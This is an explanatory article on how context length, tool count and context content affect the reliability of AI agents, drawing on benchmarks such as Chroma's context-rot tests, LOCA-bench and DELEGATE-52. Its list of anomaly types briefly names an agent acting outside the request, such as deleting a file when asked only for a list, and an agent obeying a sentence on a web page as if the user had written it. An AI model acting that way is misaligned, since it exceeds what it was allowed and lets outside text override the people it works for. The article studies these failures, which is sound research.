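# How context length and tool count affect the reliability and reproducibility of AI agents

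## What an agent reads before it acts, and what counts as anomalous behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can search a code repository, query a database or post a message to colleagues, and it can take dozens of such actions in a row without a person approving each one. Agents also make odd errors, such as calling a tool that does not exist or ignoring a rule that has been in their instructions from the start, and these errors often disappear when the agent tries the same job again. People often suspect that the cause is a large set of connected tools or a context (everything the model reads before it produces its next output) that has grown long. Testing either explanation requires knowing what was in the context when the error occurred and how it got there.

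### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) by itself only continues text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A program around the model, called the harness, runs this loop. It assembles a context and sends it to the model, which writes either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is also text, and it gives the name of a tool and values for its parameters in a fixed format. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.

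Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop stops when the model writes a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that message a "turn", which can include hundreds of tool calls. A smaller unit, the "step", is more useful for studying errors. A step is one model call plus any tool run it triggers, and a run's trajectory is the record of all its steps.

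Codex sends the full history with every request, because the model retains nothing between calls. If a fact about the task is missing from the context at step 40, the model can recover it only by calling a tool. In the first context, Codex places tool definitions, general instructions, a description of file permissions, any standing instructions for the project and a note on the working directory before the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant), which indicates how much weight the model should give it.

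### One task in three steps

Suppose a user asks which code change caused last night's checkout errors at an online shop. The agent has 58 tools from five services. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that this set-up uses about 55,000 tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one.) The other figures below are invented for illustration. The model calls an error-tracking tool at step 1, fetches recent code changes at step 2, and writes the answer at step 3.

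| Tokens in the context | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tool definitions | 55,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| User's message | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model's own earlier text and tool calls | 0 | 250 | 600 |
| Tool results | 0 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 58,050 | 62,300 | 71,650 |

The tool definitions make up 95% of what the model reads at step 1. They stay the same size while tool results accumulate, and at this pace the results would take up more of the context than the definitions after the ninth tool call. Nothing leaves the context automatically, so a wrong guess from step 2 would still be there at step 20, along with any later correction.

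Tool count, the number of definitions the model can see at one time, is a poor guide to how many tokens those definitions take up. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, gave agents 29 tools whose definitions came to little more than 2,000 tokens, or about 70 each. The 58 tools in the example average about 950 tokens each. Connecting another server both widens the choice of tools and lengthens the context, so an experiment that adds tools without holding context length fixed cannot show which change caused any decline in performance.

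Some agents load most of their tool definitions only when they need them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a feature that lets developers defer definitions in this way. The model searches the catalogue when it needs a tool, and the matching definitions, at most five by default, are added to the conversation. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the context before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. An agent with a thousand tools in its catalogue may therefore have a tool count of six.

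### MCP, compaction and temperature

Many agents get their outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* distinguishes servers, which offer data and tools, from clients, the applications that connect to them. The client requests a list of tools from each server and receives each tool's name, description and schema of expected parameters. Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The MCP specification leaves it to the client to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

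The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) made two changes that could affect reliability. First, servers should now list their tools in a fixed order. An earlier bug in Codex put MCP tools in an inconsistent order. Bolin mentions the bug because it wasted computation, but it also meant that two runs with identical tools could start from different contexts. Second, the revision removed sessions. A server that opens a shopping basket, for example, now returns an identifier, which the model has to keep in its context and copy into every later call about the basket.

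Each model has a context window, the largest context it accepts. A window of 200,000 tokens would be full after about twenty steps like those in the table. Most harnesses for long tasks therefore use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the context passes a set number of tokens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. When an agent breaks a rule, the user cannot tell from its behaviour whether the rule was lost in a summary or was still in the context, and the two problems need different remedies.

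A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature T adjusts them by raising the ratio between any two to the power 1/T. If "blue" is nine times as likely as "clear" at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and three times as likely at 2. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* includes a script in which Gemini 2.5 Flash completes a sentence about the sky at a temperature of 2, with possible endings that include "blue" and "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, though Anthropic cautioned in its 2025 documentation that even a temperature of 0 does not make results fully deterministic. Developers also can't always lower the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7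 ignores the setting, and according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, Claude Opus 5 does not support it either.

### Kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the agent's instructions, or from what the model usually does on the same task. Some odd behaviour breaks no explicit rule, so it can only be recognised by comparing it with a set of ordinary runs. The six kinds of anomaly below are all visible in a trajectory. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects the error categories of 27 papers on agents, and includes several of these kinds.

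- An invented tool: the model calls a name that matches no definition. A program can catch this by comparing the call with the tool list.
- A wrong tool or a wrong argument. Anthropic calls these the most common failures, especially with names as close as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Where a user leaves out a required value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. Calling the right tool on the wrong server seems rare: Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found it in 0.2% of runs in their standard test of 24 models.
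- A repeated call. Albayaydh and colleagues cite work on coding agents that, in long conversations, reopened files they had already processed and retried calls that had already failed.
- A forgotten instruction: the rule or goal is still in the context, and the agent's actions no longer follow it.
- A misattributed message: the model treats text from one source as if it came from another. It may obey a sentence on a web page as though the user had written it, or cite its own earlier guess as something the user confirmed. Role labels help only so far, since Codex files its note on the working directory under the user role.
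- An action outside the request, such as deleting a file when the user asked only for a list. Kamiński and colleagues write such forbidden effects into some of their tasks, and an agent that causes one fails the task outright.

An agent can behave anomalously and still complete its task. In one of Roig's scenarios, the agent has to create files in a folder that does not exist yet, and the instructions do not mention that it is missing. An agent that assumes the folder exists gets an error, creates the folder and can still finish the task. Counting only failed tasks would miss that error, but counting every error would make the agent seem less successful than it was.

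The anomaly rate is the share of runs, or of steps, in which a defined anomaly occurs under stated conditions. If an agent has a 1% chance of an anomaly at each step, independent of the other steps, about 18% of its 20-step runs and about 63% of its 100-step runs will contain at least one. A per-run comparison will therefore show a higher anomaly rate for longer runs even if the agent is as reliable at the last step as at the first.

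The measured failure rate also depends on the grader. When Kamiński and colleagues had people check the automatic scores of one model, the people agreed with 74% of all verdicts but about 95% of the passes. Most of the disputed verdicts must therefore have been failures, so the failure rate from that grader is probably too high.

### Failing always and failing sometimes

A capability failure is a task that a model never completes under the given conditions, while a reliability failure is one that it completes on some attempts but not others. If a model succeeds four times in five, it can do the task, so a developer should look for the cause of the fifth result in the conditions or the token sampling. A single failed run cannot show which kind of failure occurred, and even twenty may not be enough, because a model with a true success rate of 10% will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of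 the time.

Two measures keep the ideas apart. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent's success rate per attempt, p, is 90%, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@k), but it has only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^k). If p is 50%, those chances are 99.6% and 0.4%. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that issues refunds or edits a live database, where every attempt counts.

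Kamiński and colleagues used pass^k, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, with k = 3 on 750 tasks spread over 121 MCP servers. The best of their 24 models solved 51% of the tasks on all three attempts. For the strongest models, single-attempt accuracy was 7 to 8 percentage points higher than their pass^3 scores. If every task had the same success rate of about 58%, a model would solve only about 20% of them on all three attempts. The strongest models probably do better than that because they complete many tasks nearly every time, others almost never, and the rest unreliably. An average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will perform on a particular task.

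Every model failed on the same 31% of the tasks. Some of these may still be within the models' capability, because a model that succeeded on two attempts out of three counts as having failed. Some of the tasks were also faulty. When the team scored them again, 104 of the 750 did not match their own reference solutions, and these were 4.3 times as likely as the others to be among the tasks that every model failed.

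### Five explanations

When an agent fails at a task it can do, there are five main possible causes. The first is context rot, a decline in how well models use their context as it grows, whatever it contains. The second is particular material in the context, such as an outdated result or a document that resembles the one the agent needs. The third is a large or confusing set of tool definitions, which makes a wrong choice more likely. The fourth is the software, if the harness dropped, reordered or mislabelled something the model needed. The fifth is chance, if the model drew an unlikely output from a context that usually produces a good one.

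All five can apply to the same failure. Suppose an agent posts a customer's details to the wrong channel at step 90. Compaction had removed the correct channel's name, an old message mentioned a different channel, and two posting tools had nearly the same name. The context had also reached 150,000 tokens, and the model would have chosen correctly nine times in ten from that same context.

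## The case that length itself degrades behaviour

Context rot is the broadest of the five explanations. According to its strongest version, a model that does a task well in a short context will make more mistakes as text is added, even if that text contains no false statements, no new instructions and nothing that resembles the answer. This would happen even when the model can still repeat the fact it needs if asked. Every token in an agent's context would then make mistakes more likely, including tool definitions it never uses and tool results that are correct, so cutting almost anything would make the agent more reliable.

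Researchers cannot tell from ordinary use whether length itself degrades behaviour, because contexts usually accumulate distractors and the model's own errors as they grow. To test the effect of length alone, they have to add the text themselves and control what is in it.

### Position in the context

Early work studied how a fact's position in the context affects a model's accuracy. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) included a test in which a model answered a question from a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and the position of that document varied. In another test, the model had to return the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises the results as showing that accuracy was lowest when the fact was in the middle and higher near the beginning or end, and that no model did equally well at every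 position.

That curve has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark of long-context tasks, repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with material near the end, and on long inputs they often recalled a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), better known for its findings on length, tested newer models with a fact placed at 11 different positions and found no notable difference between the positions.

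### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks meant to stay equally hard as the context grew. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of long contexts.

In the main experiment, Chroma hid one sentence, the "needle", in essays or scientific papers and asked models a question that the sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and one of its needles was a tip to write every week. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some much vaguer, and searched the surrounding text to confirm that nothing else answered the question. It then tested every combination at eight context lengths and 11 needle positions, which took 194,480 model calls. At short lengths, the better models performed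 well even with vague needles. Performance fell as the context grew, and it fell faster when the needle was vague. Since the questions and needles were the same at every length, their difficulty alone cannot explain the decline.

In a second experiment, Chroma gave each model 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about past conversations, with either the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant passages (about 300). Every model did better with the short version. Given a full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it could not work out the number of days between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes because the dates were missing, although the history contained both. This experiment is weaker evidence that length itself degrades behaviour, because the long histories sometimes contained distractors and the models had to find the relevant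 passages before reasoning about them. The Claude models also showed the widest gap between the two versions, largely because they declined to answer when unsure, which some developers would prefer to a wrong guess.

The third experiment tested copying, which required no retrieval. The model had to reproduce a list of between 25 and 10,000 repeated words, such as "apple", with one odd word ("apples") somewhere in it. All the models got worse as the lists grew. Qwen3-8B, given 5,000 words to copy, wrote that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach. Chroma scored each copy by the number of edits needed to correct it, divided by length, so isolated errors at a constant rate would not have changed the score. The score could still worsen with length, however, because a model that goes off task can spoil the rest of the copy, and a longer copy gives it more chances to do so.

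### Worse answers from text the model can recite

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the search problem. They split each task into its evidence and its question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

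With 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, fell from 63% to 39% on the multiple-choice problems. The model still recited 97% of the problems exactly, the same share as without filler.

The team then replaced the essays with blank space. In another version, they moved the evidence next to the question, with the blank space before both. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

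| Filler | Sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | −85 | −12 | −24 | −48 |
| Blank space | −48 | −7 | −20 | −32 |
| Blank space, evidence next to question | −20 | −7 | −19 | −18 |
| Masked filler | −50 | −20 | −21 | −50 |

Blank space is unlikely to mislead a model, yet adding it lowered Llama's score by up to 48 points. The third row shows that the distance between evidence and question cannot be the only cause, and the fourth shows that the model was not simply attending to the wrong text. In both tests, however, the question came about 30,000 positions into the input, so a model with too little training on late positions could fail both. Du and colleagues link the drop to a positional bias that models acquire in training. They ran each experiment only once, but losses of 50 points are too large to attribute to chance.

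The design does not quite establish "perfect retrieval", because the model recited the evidence in one run and solved the problem in another. A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it while working on another task.

Larger models of the same period lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, one point on multiple choice and seven on mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on mathematics. Claude's multiple-choice score fell from 82% to 15%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. (The paper's figures for Claude need some caution anyway, since two of its four rows are identical.)

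If length itself degrades behaviour, shortening the context should help, so Du and colleagues also had the model copy out the relevant text and then gave it only that copy in a fresh context. On mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the score of Mistral-7B, their other small model, from 36% to 67%. Some of the gain came from the copying itself, since the method added about six points even without filler. GPT-4o gained at most four points on an established benchmark.

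### Agents in a growing environment

These tests involve one question and one answer, whereas an agent builds up its own context over many steps. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents directly. In one task, the agent collects final-exam dates from a course website and emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the amount of material on the website and in the inbox varies. The team measured the size of each environment by running a script that called the tools and counting the tokens an agent would need to read. They used 15 tasks, with five random versions of each task at each of seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task had the same tools at every size, so tool count cannot explain the results.

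| Model (late 2025) | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96% | 84% | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72% | 60% | 52% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64% | 40% | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 79% | 61% | 45% | 11% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 75% | 39% | 25% | 8% | 3% |

Some of this decline came from truncation, because the harness kept only the latest part of any context that outgrew the model's window. Claude's runs in the 128K environment averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so it was often working without its early steps. Gemini 3 Flash provides better evidence that length itself degrades behaviour. Its runs averaged 142,000 tokens in the largest environment, less than a seventh of its window, and its success rate still fell from 64% to 17%.

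A harder problem is that a larger environment generally gives the agent more records to check, even though the task's wording stays the same. A single wrong entry fails the run, so an agent with a constant error rate per record would fail more often in a larger environment, even if its use of context did not decline at all. Longer runs likewise contain more anomalies at a constant rate per step. LOCA-bench scores only the final result, so its success rates cannot separate the effect of extra work from that of context rot.

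The trajectories provide some evidence that length itself degrades behaviour. Zeng and colleagues describe errors that they rarely saw in short contexts. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped, as if it had seen the whole catalogue. Extra work alone would not explain why it stopped at the first page. Another agent read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote 2.46 into its own code. Others ignored explicit formatting instructions. When the environment grew from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 took in only 27% more tool output.

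Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar early stopping in web-search agents in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. They ran four open models on three benchmarks. As the runs grew longer, the agents more often gave up or submitted an answer they had described as uncertain. They were not running out of context space, since on two of the benchmarks no run ended without an answer. The pattern alone is weak evidence that length is the cause, because hard questions take longer to research and also produce more failures.

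To find the cause, the team removed parts of the context during the run. With nearly all the accumulated material gone, the agents almost never gave up, but many more runs never finished. Removing only the model's earlier reasoning forced the agents to redo lost work, so the average run for Qwen3.5 on one benchmark grew from 58,000 to 72,000 tokens. Yet giving up and uncertain wrong answers became less common overall. If length were the only cause, both should have become more common as runs grew longer.

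In the 128K environment, Zeng and colleagues also let models write a program that called the tools and returned only the finished result. Runs became shorter and success rates rose for all four models they tried, with GPT-5.2 improving from 39% to 49%. This should happen if length itself degrades behaviour. But a program that loops through every page of a catalogue also cannot stop early, so the shorter context may explain only part of the improvement.

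### Attention spread over more tokens

The usual explanation for a pure length effect is attention dilution. Attention is the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each attention head (a model has many) gives every available token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

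Attention weights always add up to one, so each additional token takes a share from the rest. In May 2025, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this as a reason to trim irrelevant content, according to the news site The Decoder.

Suppose a single head gives the one relevant token a score of 10 and all the others a score of 0. In a context of n tokens, the relevant token's weight is

e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1).

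Since e^10 is about 22,000, the weight on the relevant token is about 0.96 when n is 1,000, 0.18 when n is 100,000 and 0.02 when n is 1,000,000. The relevant token still has about 22,000 times the weight of any other token, but when there are a million others, together they have nearly all the weight.

The head could make up for this by scoring the relevant token higher. To keep its weight at 0.96, the score would have to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, reaching about 16.9 at a million tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that scores have a ceiling in a model with a finite vocabulary, so every head that attends to the whole context must eventually spread its attention thinly. But the theorem applies to sufficiently long contexts, and a real context window may be too short for the effect to do any harm.

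The example leaves out most of what makes a model work. Models have many heads working in parallel across many layers, and some can pick up what others miss. Training can teach heads to score relevant tokens more sharply. The contributions of irrelevant tokens may also partly cancel out, in which case a weight of 0.02 could still be enough. Irrelevant tokens also don't all score 0, and a single distractor with a score of 9 would take as much weight as about 8,100 neutral tokens. This is one reason to doubt that a token count alone can predict errors.

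Developers can also change the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens to dilution, and describes a method that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents. If the same rule applied to tokens in the example above, the relevant score would double from 10 to 20 as the context grew from a thousand to a million tokens, and the weight at a million would be above 0.99. Another approach is to limit how many tokens each head attends to. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a head can stay focused at any length if it attends to only a small set of tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) adds that the problem can return in designs that choose those tokens by averaging over several heads.

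Dilution cannot account for all the evidence either, because Llama still got worse when masking removed it completely. The other common explanation is training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models are trained on too few long examples in which the answer could be anywhere. The researchers built such examples by placing passages of about 128 tokens inside contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and writing questions that depended on those passages. After training on these examples, a version of Mistral-7B largely overcame its difficulty using facts in the middle of the context. If a shortage of such examples is the main cause, the length effect depends on how a model was trained and should shrink as developers train for it.

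### Results from 2026 models

There is good evidence that the effect has shrunk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports scores on GraphWalks, a benchmark that fills the context with a network of nodes. In the harder of its two tasks, the model must list every node a given number of steps from a starting point. The scores below are out of 100, with points lost for both missing and wrong nodes.

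| Model | 256K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 45 |

Claude's GraphWalks score at a million tokens more than quadrupled within two versions. It is still lower than at 256,000 tokens, but Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks problem also has a bigger network to search, so the remaining gap may come from the harder search. The improvement between versions was measured on the same test, so a difference in search difficulty does not explain it.

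Retrieval results are higher still. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The strong version of the length view no longer describes how well the best models find a known item in a long text, at the lengths most agents reach.

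It is less clear how much this shows about agents. Du and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell by more than a third even though its recitation score on the same problems held steady. A retrieval test would also miss two of the failures in LOCA-bench. The agent that wrote 2.46 had already retrieved 1.61 correctly. The agent that stopped after 100 products never put the rest of the catalogue into its context, whereas a needle test supplies all the text in advance.

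None of the models in the LOCA-bench paper appears in Anthropic's GraphWalks table, so readers can't use the two together to check whether a model that improves on one also improves on the other. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5, a later model, "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks", but that is a developer's description of its own product. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes and search earlier context windows in Codex, because repeated compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. This helps with text that no longer fits in the window, which is a separate problem from how well the model uses the text that does fit.

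A low retrieval score is more informative than a high one, because an agent cannot act on a fact that its model cannot find. If GPT-6 Astra overlooks something at 300,000 tokens, the cause is now unlikely to be a general inability to find facts at that length. To learn whether it would request the second page of a catalogue after 300,000 tokens of work, a developer needs a test in which the agent has to request that page.

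## The case that the content of the context matters more than its length

The second explanation for failures in long runs is that they come mainly from what the context contains. By step 80, an agent's context may hold its own earlier mistakes, outdated tool results and contradictory instructions. If this explanation is right, a context of 150,000 tokens would be fairly safe as long as everything in it were correct and relevant, but one wrong sentence could make a run fail even in a context of 5,000 tokens.

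If content matters more than length, the fix would also be different. Cutting a correct tool result would help little, and compaction could do harm if the summary kept a false claim and dropped the evidence against it.

### Breunig's four failure types

Drew Breunig, who co-founded an AI software start-up, sorted these failures into four types in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025). He was still using the same list in a conference talk published as *The State of Context Engineering* (2026).

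- Poisoning: an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it.
- Distraction: the context grows so long that the model leans on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training.
- Confusion: the model uses material that has nothing to do with the task. Breunig switches off the memory feature in chatbots because it mixes up his work with a project he is doing with his son.
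- Clash: parts of the context contradict each other, as when a newly connected tool comes with instructions that conflict with the agent's own.

Distraction is a claim about length, and Breunig's evidence for it is thin. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an agent that tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, but calls this observation anecdotal. The other three types can occur in a short context. They also overlap. Breunig classifies one study as clash but then explains its result as confusion. The labels are useful for describing a failure, but two people using them to count failures might get different totals.

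His favourite example of poisoning comes from the same Google report, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Pokémon game. In the original 1996 Pokémon Red, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for lemonade, but in the 2004 remake he wants tea. Gemini wrongly concluded that it needed the tea and, according to the report, "spent many, many hours" trying to find it or hand it over.

According to the report, such errors last because they spread to the list of goals and the running summary in the agent's context, and they can take a very long time to undo. An agent relies on the goals and summary to plan its next move. Because both are meant to outlast the detailed history, trimming old steps would leave the error in place.

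The Pokémon run is a single case, and the context may not be the only reason the error persisted. The idea of the tea probably came from training text about the remake. According to the report, Gemini made this mistake "at several points", so a fresh context might have led to it again.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to separating the effect of content from that of length. Each model had a dictionary that gave every five-letter word in it a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, added its value to a running total and reported the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake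 by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An error at turn 10 therefore did not count again at turn 11. If the chance of an error had been constant, this score would have stayed level, but it fell as the runs went on.

Either the history's growing length or the mistakes in it could have caused that fall. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns and almost the same number of tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

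After a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which supports the explanation based on length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which supports the explanation based on content. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Larger models therefore seem to avoid the decline caused by length but not the decline caused by earlier errors.

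Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of bad sums is likely to continue with another bad sum. The same tendency is useful when a developer wants the model to follow a few worked examples in the instructions.

Self-conditioning can look exactly like context rot in a log of ordinary runs. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps while its history is clean, and on 10% of steps after its first error. Over 100 steps it will make about 4.3 errors on average, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1%. About 1.4 will fall in the first 50 steps and 2.8 in the last 50. The error rate roughly doubles between the two halves of the run, even though length has no effect in this example.

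Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Asking other models to reason step by step did not eliminate the effect, so the training probably matters. This is good news for current agents, many of which use reasoning models, but the task makes mistakes easy to recover from. All the words are still in the context, so a model can ignore its old totals and add everything up again, whereas an agent that has overwritten a file can't recover so easily.

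The team also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up 20% of those on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent may repeat a mistake when it misunderstands the task in the same way each time, whatever its history contains.

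### Wrong turns in conversation

Text can be harmful without containing an outright error. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They split each instruction from established benchmarks into smaller pieces that together contained the same information, then simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

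Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, but a fall from 90 to 65 is a drop of 28%, so the two figures must be averages of different things. The decline appeared even in two-turn conversations, which makes length an unlikely cause.

The researchers found that models often fill in missing details with assumptions and offer a full solution too early. When the real details arrive, the early solution is still in the context, and the models rely on it too much. An agent could do the same if a user asks for a sales report and only later mentions that it should leave out refunds.

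This drop was mostly a loss of reliability. Aptitude, a model's performance on its better attempts, fell by about 15%, while the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled. When a model attempted the same task ten times, its best and worst results could be 50 points apart. A developer who reruns one of these conversations to investigate a bad answer may well get a good one.

Reasoning helped less here than in the running-total task. Breunig reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, fell from 98.1 to 64.1, possibly because a draft answer looks like a sensible starting point, whereas an old total is easy to disregard. But splitting the instruction also forces the model to gather requirements from several messages, which may be difficult in itself. To isolate the effect of the premature answers, a test would have to keep the split messages and delete only those answers.

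### Retrying with the failed attempt still in view

When an agent fails a task and tries again, the first attempt often stays in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A task consists of T tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt, and with a higher probability ε₁ on every later attempt, because the context now contains a failure. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore

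p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T on the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T on later ones,

and the chance of at least one success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Yang applied this to the published results of Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, it would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the real figure, p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, has to be only 11.3%. With eight tool calls per task, the error rate per call would be 3.4% on the first attempt and 23.9% on retries, about seven times as high.

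The model's near-exact fit to the data was almost guaranteed, because Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2% that the model reproduces. A simpler account without contamination fits just as well. If Verdent could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others 94% of the time, it would score about 76% on the first attempt and 81% within three.

Yang's other examples also support that account. Two agents that started each retry with a fresh context fell even further short of the score predicted for independent attempts. One of them, USEagent, solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% predicted from its first-attempt score. Yang attributes those gaps to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain Verdent's gap.

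His advice to clear the context before every retry follows from the assumption that a failed attempt always makes the next one worse. That may often be true, but a failed attempt can also contain useful work. When Xia and colleagues removed their search agents' earlier reasoning, the agents had to redo some of it. A direct test would compare an agent's success rates on second attempts at the same tasks with and without the first attempt in its context.

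### Damage that survives a new session

Clearing the context does not help if the agent has already saved its mistake in a file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how such mistakes build up, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music.

Each test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. The team ran ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits) and scored how much of the original content survived, using a program written for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but reordering the ingredients does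 not.

They tested 19 models. The middle columns below show the average score out of 100 after a given number of edits. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 87 | 81 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 80 | 73 | 50% |
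| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 79 | 72 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91 | 73 | 64 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 62 | 48 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 19 | 15 | 96% |

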